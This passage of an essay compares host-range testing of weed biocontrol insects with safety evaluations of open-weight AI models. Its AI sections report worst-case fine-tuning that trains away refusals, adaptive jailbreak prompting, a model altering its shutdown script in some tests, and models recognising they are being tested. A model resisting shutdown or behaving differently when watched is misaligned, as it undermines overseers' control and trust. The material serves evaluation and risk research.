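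The remaining ground was an experiment on a local leaf beetle, *Conchyloctenia tigrina*, whose behaviour in the field biologists already knew. It too fed on eggplant in indoor cages, but it preferred its natural hosts in large outdoor ones. The researchers could therefore check the cage results against the beetle's known behaviour, and they concluded that the cage results had been given too much weight.

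According to Heap, the release was a spectacular success, with no field reports of damage to other plants. A lack of reports is weaker evidence than a survey that looked for damage, especially for wild plants, which farmers don't monitor.

South Africa made a similar decision when it allowed the release of a tortoise beetle, *Gratiana spadicea*. Hill and Hulley (1995), in *Biology and Host Range of Gratiana spadicea*, reared its larvae on eggplant and on 8 of 11 native *Solanum* species, but the adults rarely fed or laid eggs on those plants. Pestinfo-Wiki's *Gratiana spadicea (weed bioagent)* reports that collectors have found the beetle only on its target weed. Olckers, Medal and Gandolfo (2002), in *Insect Herbivores Associated with Species of Solanum (Solanaceae)*, surveyed insects on related weeds in Argentina and Paraguay and found none that attacked cultivated eggplant.

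But researchers judged another tortoise beetle, *Gratiana lutescens*, unsuitable for South Africa because it could lay eggs and develop on eggplant and native species. By 2000, they had also rejected eight of the 11 candidates tested against bugweed, an invasive tree in the same genus as eggplant, based on quarantine results. Some of those insects may have been safe, but researchers can't find that out while the insects stay in quarantine.

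Australia rejected *L. texana*. Heap notes that Australian regulators rely mainly on quarantine experiments, whereas South Africa seems to have given more weight to field studies and expert opinion. The Australian results were also worse, because the beetle damaged potatoes and laid eggs on native plants even when the weed was available.

### Open-field tests

Researchers can avoid the effects of a cage by planting the test species outdoors where the insect already lives. They then watch whether the insect finds the plants, feeds on them and lays eggs. Researchers published about 75 such studies between 1963, when the first appeared, and the end of 2015. Before 1995, nearly half of the studies served as a general screen of an insect's diet. After 1999, only 11 percent did, and most were attempts to resolve conflicting earlier results.

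The layout determines what the test can reveal. Many early researchers scattered a few test plants among a natural stand of the weed, which gave the insect little reason to leave its usual food. Others used more test plants than weeds. One experiment had a row of yellow starthistle, the weed, with four rows of safflower on either side. A weevil infested 54 percent of the starthistle plants and none of the 1,021 safflower plants.

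Even a result like this can't prove that the risk is zero. If the true chance of attack on each plant is p, and the plants are independent, the chance that n plants all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a small probability a gives the highest attack rate that is still plausible:

p = 1 − a^(1/n)

At 99.9 percent confidence (a = 0.001), 300 untouched plants are consistent with an attack rate of up to about 2.3 percent. For the 1,021 safflower plants, the limit is about 0.7 percent, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 6,900 plants. As of 2014, APHIS had not issued a permit for the weevil despite its field results, because the insect had attacked crops in no-choice tests.

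In a two-phase test, researchers let insects settle on a plot containing the weed and other plants, then remove the weed to see what the insects do. Briese and colleagues did this with four candidate insects for controlling blue heliotrope. Two soon left the plot and a third lingered for several days, but the fourth quickly moved onto another plant and fed on it. A test with the weed always present would not have shown this.

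Researchers in China used three layouts to test whether a beetle that eats ragweed would also lay eggs on sunflowers. It laid none of its eggs on sunflowers when the two plants grew in alternating rings, 0.1 percent when the ragweed stood in a separate central block, and 3 percent in a two-phase test.

Open-field tests tend to understate the danger. A plant may avoid attack only because it flowers at the wrong time in the insect's home region, or because few insects are around that season. Researchers also often can't include the plants they care about most, since they would have to bring them into another country and keep them from spreading. The Australian team didn't consider it feasible to plant native Australian *Solanum* species in the United States.

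They did take eggplant to Texas. Heap's preliminary account concluded that the beetle doesn't use eggplant as a host in the field. *Predicting the realised host-range of Leptinotarsa texana with open-field experiments* (Lefoe, Goolsby and colleagues, 2023) later reported all five experiments more cautiously. The beetles laid no eggs on eggplant, but they laid so few on the weed that this couldn't show whether they would use eggplant as a host. The paper also reported evidence of spillover, which is temporary attack on another plant by insects that have built up on the target weed. When beetles had stripped the weed, larvae could damage eggplants nearby.

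### The equivalent tests for AI models

AI evaluators can run a similar range of tests by removing a model's safeguards one at a time, first the provider's filters and then the trained refusals.

| Test | What evaluators change | Likely error for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity test of the model as shipped | Nothing | Too low, because users can remove safeguards |
| Guardrail-free test | Switch off the provider's filters | Too low, because trained refusals remain |
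| Test with refusals removed | Train the model to comply | Too low if users add skills or better tools |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | Also train it in a dangerous field | Too high for most users, too low if attackers have better methods |

The propensity test is the closest to an open-field test, because both record ordinary behaviour with every barrier in place. Removing the model's refusals is more like a no-choice test, because the evaluator takes away its usual alternative to a harmful answer. Worst-case fine-tuning goes further than any host-range test, since the biological equivalent would be breeding the beetle to eat eggplant before putting it in the cage.

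*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of recent open models had estimated harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. That rate describes only the released version, which a determined attacker can change.

A run of refusals, like a run of untouched plants, doesn't rule out occasional failures. A model that refuses 300 randomly chosen harmful requests in a row could still comply with about 2 percent of similar ones. An attacker also doesn't choose requests at random, and can keep rewording one until the model complies.

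### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did their study before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. They applied their method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in biology and cybersecurity. They left out a third category that OpenAI tracks, AI self-improvement, because they judged the model to be far from dangerous there.

They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained it further on biology tasks with a web browser, and separately on practice hacking challenges.

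In a propensity test, the released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. In a capability test on the same questions, a fine-tuned version scored above the level the researchers had set for human experts. The model still fell short of experts after extra training on a different test, which involved finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The researchers made two kinds of comparison. The first was with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. On further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

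The second comparison was with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, though often by a small margin. On the SecureBio tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with browsing. But the researchers didn't fine-tune the other three models, so the measured lead is probably too large. Before gpt-oss was fine-tuned, another open-weight model usually scored at or near its level.

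Further training barely improved the model's performance on cybersecurity tasks, and it still scored below o3. The model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time poorly or giving up on a promising approach. In simulated networks that required a long chain of steps, no model succeeded without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release.

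They also acknowledge that the model may be capable of more than they measured. They used fairly little training data and simple software tools, and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. A no-choice test usually errs on the side of caution, but evaluators can't assume the same of worst-case fine-tuning, because an attacker might fine-tune the model better than they did.

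### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside organisations to review the method, including METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR assessed only how well the experiments would bring out dangerous abilities, not whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It says it changed no conclusions, but it removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request.

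METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. o3 had beaten the expert level on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a model's score on it might determine whether OpenAI treated the model as dangerous. An early version of the test had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected the test, reran it on all the models, and added training examples closer to what it measured.

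OpenAI's model card lists nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR considers five of the six urgent ones implemented. The sixth was a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share the thresholds or its reasons for choosing them.

Readers of the study can see the scores and the comparison models, but they can't check whether the fine-tuned model came close to the limit. For the beetle tests, by contrast, Heap published the number of larvae and adults for each plant, so readers can judge the danger themselves.

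### Tests of later open models

By July 2026, another developer, Thinking Machines Lab, had combined several of these approaches to test its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small (*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026). Its own evaluators measured the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, their ability to use that knowledge, and their responses to harmful requests in 17 languages. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find worst-case capabilities.

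Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested weapons and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether a model that is easy to use or customise could make a familiar capability more accessible, which a test score alone wouldn't show.

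DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026. Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a Beijing News report, lists three questions DeepSeek's evaluators must answer in order: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. If DeepSeek plans to release a model openly, it will test the model a second time with its service filters switched off. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that those filters aren't included with the weights, so a test that uses them evaluates a product that downloaders won't have.

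Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports results for the model with and without guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but could not revise its findings. Without guardrails, the model altered its shutdown script in 40 percent of the tests where it could do so, compared with 12 percent with guardrails. The model showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

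Concordia AI saw frequent signs that the model recognised it was being tested, including on the benchmark for resisting shutdown, and warns against reading too much into these results. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, much as a beetle behaves differently outside a small cage. Biologists can say that the cage usually exaggerates the danger, but it is unclear whether a test the model recognises overstates or understates it.

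Concordia AI also tried to bypass the model's safeguards with persistent, adaptive prompts. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, and guardrails restored 18 to 47 points. But Concordia AI tested the model through DeepSeek's servers, without direct access to the weights. The results without guardrails therefore show what a downloader could get with clever prompts, and someone who retrained the model might get more.

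### How much weight the worst case deserves

South Africa could reasonably discount its cage results because the barriers that the cage had removed would return in the field. A free beetle can leave an eggplant and follow its usual cues to look for silverleaf nightshade, and nobody is likely to prevent it from doing so.

A user who wants harmful answers from an open-weight model can switch off its filters, train away its refusals and add tools, and can keep these changes in place for as long as they want. The model's good behaviour in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence of what that user will get. This suggests that evaluators should give a no-choice result more weight for an open-weight model than biologists give it for an insect. The argument rests on the difference between insects and models, and no one has tested it by comparing predictions with later misuse.

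One objection to judging a model by its worst case is that few people could carry it out. Wallace and colleagues assumed a budget in the millions and used OpenAI's best training methods. They note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. On this view, judging a model this way is like rejecting a beetle because an expert breeder might, after years of work, produce a strain that eats eggplant.

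That reply is convincing for attackers who have to do all the work themselves, but one skilled person can do the work and publish the result for everyone else. METR notes that OpenAI's study excluded a case like this, in which a biology start-up with greater resources retrains the model and releases the new weights. Much of the improvement in biology also came from the easier steps, removing refusals and adding a browser.

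Fine-tuning can't remove other barriers that lie outside the model. A would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. A high score on a worst-case test therefore shows what a model could be made to do, but is much weaker evidence of how much harm would follow.

Evaluators could make the worst case easier to interpret by reporting results for each step towards it separately. Wallace and colleagues did part of this when they published results for the original model, a version without refusals, and versions with further training. The attacker's budget hardly matters if most of the danger appears as soon as the refusals are gone. If the danger appears only after expensive specialist training, it matters a great deal how many people could do that training and whether any of them would share the trained model.

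## What host-range testing missed

Biologists use host-range tests to predict which plants an insect will eat, and they can only check the prediction by releasing the insect and seeing what it eats. Hinz and colleagues collected the results of nearly 150 years of releases against weeds. Most agents had no recorded effect on other plants. When an agent unexpectedly attacked a plant, it was usually because nobody had tested that plant.

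### What the 2019 review counted

The review covers 1,517 releases of 457 agents up to 2008. Each release is the introduction of one agent to one country, from one source, against one weed. The reviewers searched a world catalogue, earlier reviews, theses and unpublished reports for attacks on other plants, and asked researchers when information was missing or unclear. They counted attacks on native plants and on useful plants, such as crops and ornamentals. They excluded attacks that occurred only in laboratories or field trials, and attacks only on invasive relatives of the target weed.

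Sixty of the agents (13.1 percent) had attacked a non-target plant in the field, and 122 of the releases (8.0 percent) had led to such attacks. Some releases led to more than one kind of attack. For example, Australia's single release of *Aconophora compressa*, a sap-sucking bug, against the shrub lantana led to three kinds of attack on different plants. The reviewers counted each kind separately, which gave 132 cases, and sorted them by how long the attack could last.

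| Kind of attack | What the insects do | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral damage | Feed on unrelated plants for a few days or weeks during an outbreak, but cannot breed on them | 19 | 14.4% |
| Spillover | Attack relatives of the weed, but do not persist without it | 58 | 43.9% |
| Sustained attack | Keep up a population on another plant, with or without the weed | 43 | 32.6% |
| Unclear | Too little information to decide | 12 | 9.1% |

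About three-quarters of the cases involved plants in the same family as the weed, which supports Wapshere's practice of testing close relatives first.

The record has improved over time. Of the agents first released by 1960, 18.2 percent attacked other plants, compared with 9.9 percent of those first released between 1991 and 2008. The share of releases that led to an attack fell from 14.8 to 5.3 percent, and the share of agents causing sustained attack fell from 12 to 1 percent. Hinz and colleagues suggest that tests improved, import rules became stricter, or both. Part of the fall may also reflect shorter observation, since people have had a century to notice what an insect released in the 1910s eats, but only a decade or two for one released in the 2000s.

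### How much harm the attacks did

These figures give equal weight to a beetle that nibbles a few leaves and a moth that threatens a species. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, graded the damage on a five-step scale adapted from one that New Zealand's regulator uses for new organisms. "Minimal" means occasional feeding, and "minor" means damage from which the plants recover. From "moderate" upwards, the damage harms the plant's population, and "massive" means rapid decline and the loss of species.

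Of the 512 agents released by May 2012, 43 had a recorded impact that the two researchers could grade. They rated 33 of these as minimal and six as minor. Only four agents, or 0.8 percent of those released, were rated moderate or worse: the cactus moth and three weevils that feed on thistles. The only impact rated massive was the cactus moth's attack on a rare cactus in Florida, where nobody had meant to release the moth.

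Hinz and colleagues found more agents attacking other plants, but they too put serious harm below 1 percent. Besides the cactus moth, they named two of the three weevils, *Rhinocyllus conicus* and *Larinus carlinae*, as able to reduce native plant populations. Suckling and Sforza were unsure about the third weevil and said that their "moderate" rating might be too high.

### Plants that nobody tested

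Hinz and colleagues judged 70 of the 132 cases predictable, meaning that information available before release pointed to the attack, whether or not anyone acted on it. In 58 of the other 62 cases, testers had never tested the insect on the plant it attacked.

One of those plants was fiddlewood, a popular garden tree in Australia. After *Aconophora* attacked it there, researchers surveyed the bug more thoroughly in Mexico, its native range, and found it living on fiddlewood in low numbers. If they had known this earlier, they would probably have put the tree on the test list.

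In 1968, biologists introduced the European weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* to North America to control musk thistle and other invasive thistles. Its larvae develop in the flower heads and destroy the seeds. Field records from Europe had already shown that it used several kinds of thistle, including members of *Cirsium*, the genus to which many native American thistles belong, so biologists had warning that it might attack native thistles. But the rules of the time didn't require tests on native plants, and testers tried only one native *Cirsium*, in feeding trials with adult weevils.

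The weevil now uses about a third of the native *Cirsium* species that researchers have examined. In Nebraska, it has cut the seed production of Platte thistle, and the number of plants in study plots has fallen sharply. Hinz and colleagues consider the weevil's attacks predictable from the European records. Landcare Research's *How Safe Are Biocontrol Agents for Weeds?* (2008) notes that people in the 1960s anticipated the effect on native thistles but didn't consider it important. The test list was short because few people valued the plants it left out.

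The closest AI case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image-generation model. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, people discovered only after the model's release that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn but still circulates widely. It is unclear what its developers checked before release, so they may not have tested for this, or they may have tested and missed it.

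A developer can also omit the whole list of tests. When DeepSeek released its open model V3.2 in December 2025, the documentation mentioned no safety tests. The publication Transformer wrote that the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without reporting them.

### Attacks that testers expected to be slight

In 21 of the 70 predictable cases, people had underestimated how much the agent would attack the plant. Nineteen of those 21 cases involved the three thistle weevils in North America.

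The weevil *Larinus carlinae* (*Larinus planus* in older papers) had reached the United States by accident, and biologists considered using it against Canada thistle. Canadian researchers tested it on five native thistles. It preferred Canada thistle and developed better on it, so they predicted that it would only occasionally feed and lay eggs on the native species. Canada released the weevil in 1990, and people in the western United States began distributing it in 1991. In Colorado in 2000, it destroyed more seed on a native thistle than on Canada thistle.

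The tests correctly showed that the weevil could use native thistles. The mistake was to conclude that the weevil would do these thistles little harm because it preferred the weed.

Arnett and Louda (2002), in *Re-test of Rhinocyllus conicus host specificity, and the prediction of ecological risk*, tested one possible reason the same inference had failed for *Rhinocyllus*, that the weevil had evolved a taste for native thistles. They collected weevils in Nebraska, about 28 generations after the introduction, and put them in cages that each held a branch of musk thistle and a branch of Platte thistle. The weevils laid eggs on musk thistle in 93 percent of the cages and on Platte thistle in 68 percent, and laid significantly more eggs on musk thistle. In a field experiment, larvae were also heavier after six weeks on musk thistle. The weevil's preference was therefore much the same as in the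 original tests.

Their explanation was that musk thistle, the weevils' preferred food, doesn't grow in the Sand Hills prairie where Platte thistle lives. Weevils that spread there used Platte thistle instead. Arnett and Louda point out that a successful programme could have the same effect elsewhere, because making the weed scarce leaves the agent's second-choice plant more exposed.

Open-weight models may present a similar problem. In OpenAI's tests, its closed model o3 generally did at least as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. A person planning an attack might well prefer o3, but OpenAI can close their account. That person would then be in much the same position as the weevils in the Sand Hills, and what matters is how useful the best model still available to them is. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open models that people could already download, which addresses this question better.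 The parallel is an inference from how users could behave, not from a recorded case of misuse.

### Testing one population and releasing another

The gorse pod moth, *Cydia succedana*, feeds on the seeds of gorse, a European shrub that has invaded New Zealand. Testers there concluded the moth would be safe, and New Zealand released it in 1992. Six years later it was also living on Scotch broom, French broom, tree lupin and a species of trefoil.

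In *Why did specificity testing fail to predict the field host-range*, Paynter, Gourlay and colleagues (2008) traced part of the problem to the moths' origin. Testers had used moths from southern England, but New Zealand also released the offspring of moths from Portugal. According to Landcare Research, the programme added these to increase genetic diversity. Later tests showed the Portuguese moths did better on the other plants. Judging by genetic analysis, the two populations belonged to the same species, so a permit that named only the species would have covered both.

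Timing made the problem worse, because the moths were often active when gorse had no flowers or pods, and most of their attacks on other plants happened then. The damage was slight and limited to introduced plants, some of which are weeds. Even so, New Zealand researchers now release agents only from populations they have tested.

AI developers can make the same kind of mistake by testing one version of a model and releasing another. When Meta announced its open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it quoted an experimental chat version's score on a public ranking but released the weights of a different version. The ranking measured which answers people liked, so the mismatch misled people about quality rather than safety. A safety result could mislead people in the same way.

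AI developers can prevent this error more easily than biologists can, because two copies of a weight file can be identical, while two groups of moths are never genetically identical. A developer can calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and publish it with the test results. Anyone who downloads the model can then confirm that it is the version the evaluators tested. The check works only if the evaluators have the file. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's servers, so it had to rely on DeepSeek to provide the right model.

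### A test that gave the beetle the wrong choice

Tests of the broom seed beetle, *Bruchidius villosus*, gave a false negative in the strict sense, because testers had tried the beetle on tagasaste, the plant it later attacked. New Zealand released the beetle in the 1980s to control Scotch broom. In 1999, researchers found it emerging from the seeds of tagasaste, a Canary Islands shrub that farmers grow as fodder.

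Haines, Syrett and colleagues, in *Ruling out a host-range expansion*, checked the original laboratory notebooks. Testers in Britain had run no-choice tests on 13 other plants but left out tagasaste because it doesn't produce pods in the British climate. Testers in New Zealand had offered the beetle tagasaste only alongside broom, and the beetle laid all its eggs on the broom.

In the field, beetles often can't choose between broom and tagasaste, because tagasaste produces pods earlier in the year. A female looking for somewhere to lay her eggs may find only tagasaste. The choice test left out the season when the beetle was most likely to accept tagasaste, even though it seemed more natural than confining a beetle with a single plant.

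Haines and colleagues also collected new beetles from the original site in England and repeated the test. This time the beetles laid some eggs on tagasaste, although they still strongly preferred broom. The species had therefore probably been willing to use tagasaste all along, and the first test had missed it.

The original test was also small, with one or two cages for each plant and five females in each cage. When Haines and colleagues ran ten cages, the beetles laid eggs on tagasaste in only four. If 60 percent of cages typically have no eggs, the chance of finding none in two cages is 0.6², or 36 percent, and the chance of finding none in ten is about 0.6 percent. This is a rough estimate from one experiment, but it suggests that the original testers had a substantial chance of missing the problem even with the test they chose.

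Australian researchers also missed it when they tested beetles from New Zealand in 1994. They too offered tagasaste only alongside broom, and concluded that the beetle was safe. A second laboratory's agreement adds little reassurance if its test has the same flaw as the first.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the beetle does. Haines and colleagues call its attack on tagasaste seed substantial, while Hinz and colleagues report that it destroys a fairly small share of the seed and is unlikely to reduce the plant's population.

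AI developers made a comparable mistake when they judged open models by their refusal rates. Several teams could measure refusals carefully and agree on the results, yet all miss what a model can do after a user trains the refusals away.

Hinz and colleagues found four false negatives, including the gorse pod moth and the broom seed beetle. The third is a wasp that South Africa released in 1982 against an Australian acacia. In choice tests, females tried to lay eggs on the related blackwood tree, but no galls formed. In the field, galls appeared on blackwood when the wasps were extremely numerous, but the attacks later stopped.

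India introduced a leaf beetle to control parthenium weed. The beetle didn't eat sunflowers at all in tests, but it fed on their leaves in the field. Researchers found that parthenium pollen had blown onto the leaves and stimulated the beetles to eat. The cage tests had included the beetle and the sunflower but not the pollen. An AI evaluator could similarly miss a skill that appears only when a user gives the model a particular tool or document.

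### Harm through the food web

Host-range tests also can't detect harm from an insect that eats only its target. Biologists introduced two species of gall fly to North America to control spotted knapweed. The larvae spend the winter in the knapweed's seed heads, where deer mice eat them. Suckling and Sforza report that the flies increased the number of mice, and they rated the possible ecological harm as moderate but called it hypothetical until better evidence was available. They reasoned that the harm would last only until the knapweed declined or something else changed.

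Deer mice also carry a hantavirus that can kill people, so more mice could increase the risk to human health. Testing which plants the flies eat would not have revealed this risk. Researchers have suggested that such effects are most likely when an agent becomes abundant without reducing its weed, because the agent then remains a plentiful source of food. If so, testing how well an agent controls its weed also helps to assess its safety.

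A successful agent can also cause indirect harm. Beetles that strip the leaves from saltcedar, an invasive tree in the western United States, can remove nesting habitat for an endangered bird, the southwestern willow flycatcher. Hinz and colleagues left indirect effects out of their review because few examples were documented, so the 13.1 percent figure doesn't include these effects.

An open model could also do harm without anyone misusing it. Suppose a model makes it easy to write plausible reports of software faults, and well-meaning users send thousands of them to the volunteers who maintain free software. The volunteers might then have less time to repair serious faults. A capability test could miss this harm because the model would be doing exactly what its developer intended, and the harm would come from how other people had to respond.

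### Agents with a broad diet

The review covers only agents released against weeds, and testers have generally screened these more carefully than agents released against insects. Even in the late 1990s, only a few countries, notably Australia and New Zealand, had begun to test insect-eating agents on species other than their targets.

Biologists released *Compsilura concinnata*, a European fly whose larvae develop inside caterpillars, in North America in the early 1900s to control two invasive moths, the gypsy moth and the browntail moth. They didn't formally test the fly's host range, and it attacks more than 200 species.

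The gypsy moth produces one generation a year, and its caterpillars are available only in early summer. The fly produces several generations a year, so it needs other caterpillars later in the season. The caterpillars of the large native silk moths are among the few available then, and the fly has devastated them. A tester who knew both life cycles could have predicted that the fly would need other hosts, even without knowing which ones.

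A modern weed programme would reject an agent with such a broad diet. AI developers can't apply the same rule to a general-purpose model, because people use it for its wide range of skills. In this respect an open model is more like *Compsilura* than like a specialist weevil. The low rates of harm in weed control come largely from agents that biologists chose for their narrow diets, so those rates give little reason to expect open models to cause as little harm.

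### What "less than 1 percent" leaves out

Hinz and colleagues correctly report that false negatives occurred in less than 1 percent of releases, but the percentage depends on what the four cases are divided by.

| Four false negatives as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| All 1,517 releases | 0.3% |
| All 457 agents | 0.9% |
| All 132 cases of attack | 3.0% |
| The 62 unpredicted cases | 6.5% |

The first two rows include releases from before 1960, when biologists often did no tests. A release without a test can't produce a false negative, so including it lowers the rate without showing that the tests were accurate.

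The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. People had relevant evidence before the release in 74 cases, made up of the 70 predictable cases and the four false negatives. If the 21 underestimates count as errors along with the four false negatives, the prediction was wrong in 25 of the 74 cases, or about a third.

None of these figures measures how often an agent that looks safe turns out not to be, which is what a regulator is most likely to ask. New Zealand has some of the most thorough follow-up surveys, and in 2008 Landcare Research published the results for 25 insects, mites and fungi.

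| Predicted attack on other plants | Agents surveyed | Agents that attacked other plants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 2 |
| Potentially minor | 8 | 3 |
| Potentially major | 3 | 1 |

Two of the 14 agents expected to attack only their target weeds, the broom seed beetle and the gorse pod moth, also attacked other plants (14 percent). Surveys found no such damage from seven of the 11 agents that were expected to cause some. Both rates are very uncertain because there were so few agents. The three predictions of potentially major damage came from experience in the United States, because nobody had first tested the St John's wort agents on New Zealand plants.

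Claims about AI models need the same care. Transformer noted in December 2025 that there were few concrete examples of people using DeepSeek's models to cause serious harm. But if most models released so far were too weak to be dangerous, the scarcity of reported harm is weak evidence that safety tests would identify a dangerous one.

### Attacks nobody recorded and agents nobody released

The number of known attacks also depends on how hard people look. Hinz and colleagues acknowledge that many records began with a chance observation. In New Zealand, eight of the 50 agents released, or 16 percent, had attacked other plants. But researchers had systematically surveyed only 33 agents, and the rate is 24 percent if only those are counted. Comparable survey figures aren't available for other regions. Africa and Oceania have fewer recorded attacks than expected, which may reflect limited monitoring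 or the use of agents that had already proved safe elsewhere.

Hinz and colleagues argue that people would probably have noticed major damage, as do Suckling and Sforza. That seems reasonable for a conspicuous plant in a well-studied country, but less so for a rare plant that declines slowly. Researchers have often struggled to measure an agent's effects even on the target weeds. Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* describes a review of more than 425 papers. Fewer than 3 percent of them were designed well enough to detect a decline in the weed and also found a measurable effect.

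The opposite error, rejecting a safe insect, is even harder to count. New Zealand researchers abandoned a promising stem-mining weevil for controlling broom because tests suggested it might damage kowhai, a native tree. They may have been right, but only releasing the weevil could have settled the question. Paynter, Fowler and Groenteman (2017), in *Making weed biological control predictable, safer and more effective*, say that the difficulty of predicting field behaviour from laboratory results is "undoubtedly preventing releases of safe and effective agents".

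The review therefore measures how released agents behaved, but it can't show how well testing separates safe agents from dangerous ones. A system that rejected nearly every agent would have an excellent safety record, and so would an AI developer that kept most of its models closed. In either case, outsiders would find it hard to tell which of the rejected agents or withheld models could have been released safely.

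### Why omissions matter more than misread tests

Of the 132 recorded cases, 58 were unpredicted attacks on plants that nobody had tested, and only four were attacks on plants that testers had cleared. Of the 43 cases of sustained attack, 20 were on plants that nobody had tested and two were on plants that testers had cleared. The other 21 came from five agents whose attacks were predictable. Hinz and colleagues conclude that a better choice of test plants could have prevented more than 90 percent of the unpredicted attacks.

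That last figure is partly a product of their method. They generally classed an attack on an untested plant as unpredicted. When records didn't show whether a plant had been tested, they checked the test lists for other agents against the same weed, and if that didn't help, they assumed it was untested. There are also far more untested plants than tested ones, so most surprises would probably involve untested plants even if the tests were mediocre.

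The causes are also more mixed in the most serious cases than in the totals. *Rhinocyllus* harmed native thistles after testers left nearly all of them off the test list. Testers did try *Larinus* on five native thistles but misjudged the results, so a longer list might not have prevented the damage it caused.

Even so, the record suggests that leaving tests out did more damage overall than misreading them. For an AI developer with limited time, this is a reason to test for another kind of harm before measuring a familiar one more precisely. This advice is less reliable for AI than for weed control, because the tests tend to err in different directions. Cage tests usually exaggerate what an insect will eat, which helps explain why so few of the plants they cleared were attacked. AI tests can easily understate what a model can do, so developers should expect a larger share of their mistakes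 to come from capabilities they tested and judged safe.

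## From test results to a decision to release

Regulators have to decide whether to allow an insect's release based on egg counts and survival rates from host-range tests. South African experts relied on judgement when they cleared the silverleaf nightshade beetles. In 2015, Quentin Paynter and colleagues in New Zealand published a risk score that regulators can check against what earlier agents did in the field. AI developers also judge a new model by comparison, usually with models that people can already use. But those models keep improving, so developers may release a model one year that they would have held back the year before.

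### A risk score for each plant

Biologists have long recorded how well an insect does on different plants. Paynter's *To release or not* cites H. C. F. Newton, who in 1933 published survival rates for beetles on ragwort and a range of other plants. Testers usually assumed that an insect that did poorly on a plant in the laboratory was unlikely to attack it outdoors. Paynter asked whether there was a level of laboratory performance below which insects didn't attack a plant outdoors.

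Landcare Research's *Data Diving Provides Pearls of Wisdom* describes how a researcher reviewed the test records of 23 New Zealand agents. He listed the plants growing in the country that could support each agent in no-choice tests, and calculated how well the agent did on each plant compared with the target weed. He then compared the results with field records.

The score combines two ratios. Relative preference is the number of eggs females lay on the test plant divided by the number they lay on the weed. Relative survival is the share of young that reach adulthood on the test plant divided by the share that reach it on the weed.

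risk score = relative preference × relative survival

Suppose females lay 40 eggs on a native plant for every 100 they lay on the weed, and 40 percent of larvae survive on the native plant compared with 80 percent on the weed. The relative preference is 0.4 and the relative survival is 0.5, so the score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. This matches the number of new adults, since 80 larvae become adults on the weed and 16 on the native plant, a fifth as many. Multiplying the ratios makes sense because a plant produces new adults only if females lay eggs on it and the larvae survive there.

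Paynter and colleagues found that agents didn't attack plants that scored below a threshold, and that attack became likely above it. The lowest relative survival at which anyone had reported an attack was 0.34. This figure applies only to relative survival, not to the combined score. The plant in the example has a combined score of only 0.20, but its relative survival of 0.5 is well above 0.34.

Heap's figures for *Leptinotarsa texana*, the beetle that Australia rejected, can only illustrate what the multiplication adds, because the egg counts come from one tent with few plants.

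| Plant | Relative preference | Relative survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Solanum petrophilum* | 1.50 | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| *Solanum aridicola* | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| *Solanum ferocissimum* | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |

On the combined score, *S. petrophilum* is the plant in danger, since it suited the beetle slightly better than the weed did. A regulator who looked only at survival would instead worry most about *S. ferocissimum*.

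New Zealand's regulators have adopted the threshold approach, and they relied on it when assessing *Chrysolina abchasica*, a leaf beetle from Georgia that eats the invasive shrub tutsan. The beetle could develop on New Zealand's native *Hypericum* species, which belong to the same genus as tutsan, and researchers couldn't import those plants into Georgia for an open-field test. But the native species scored well below the threshold, so the regulators approved the beetle. Researchers planned to monitor it closely to find out whether the prediction holds.

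### How far to trust the score

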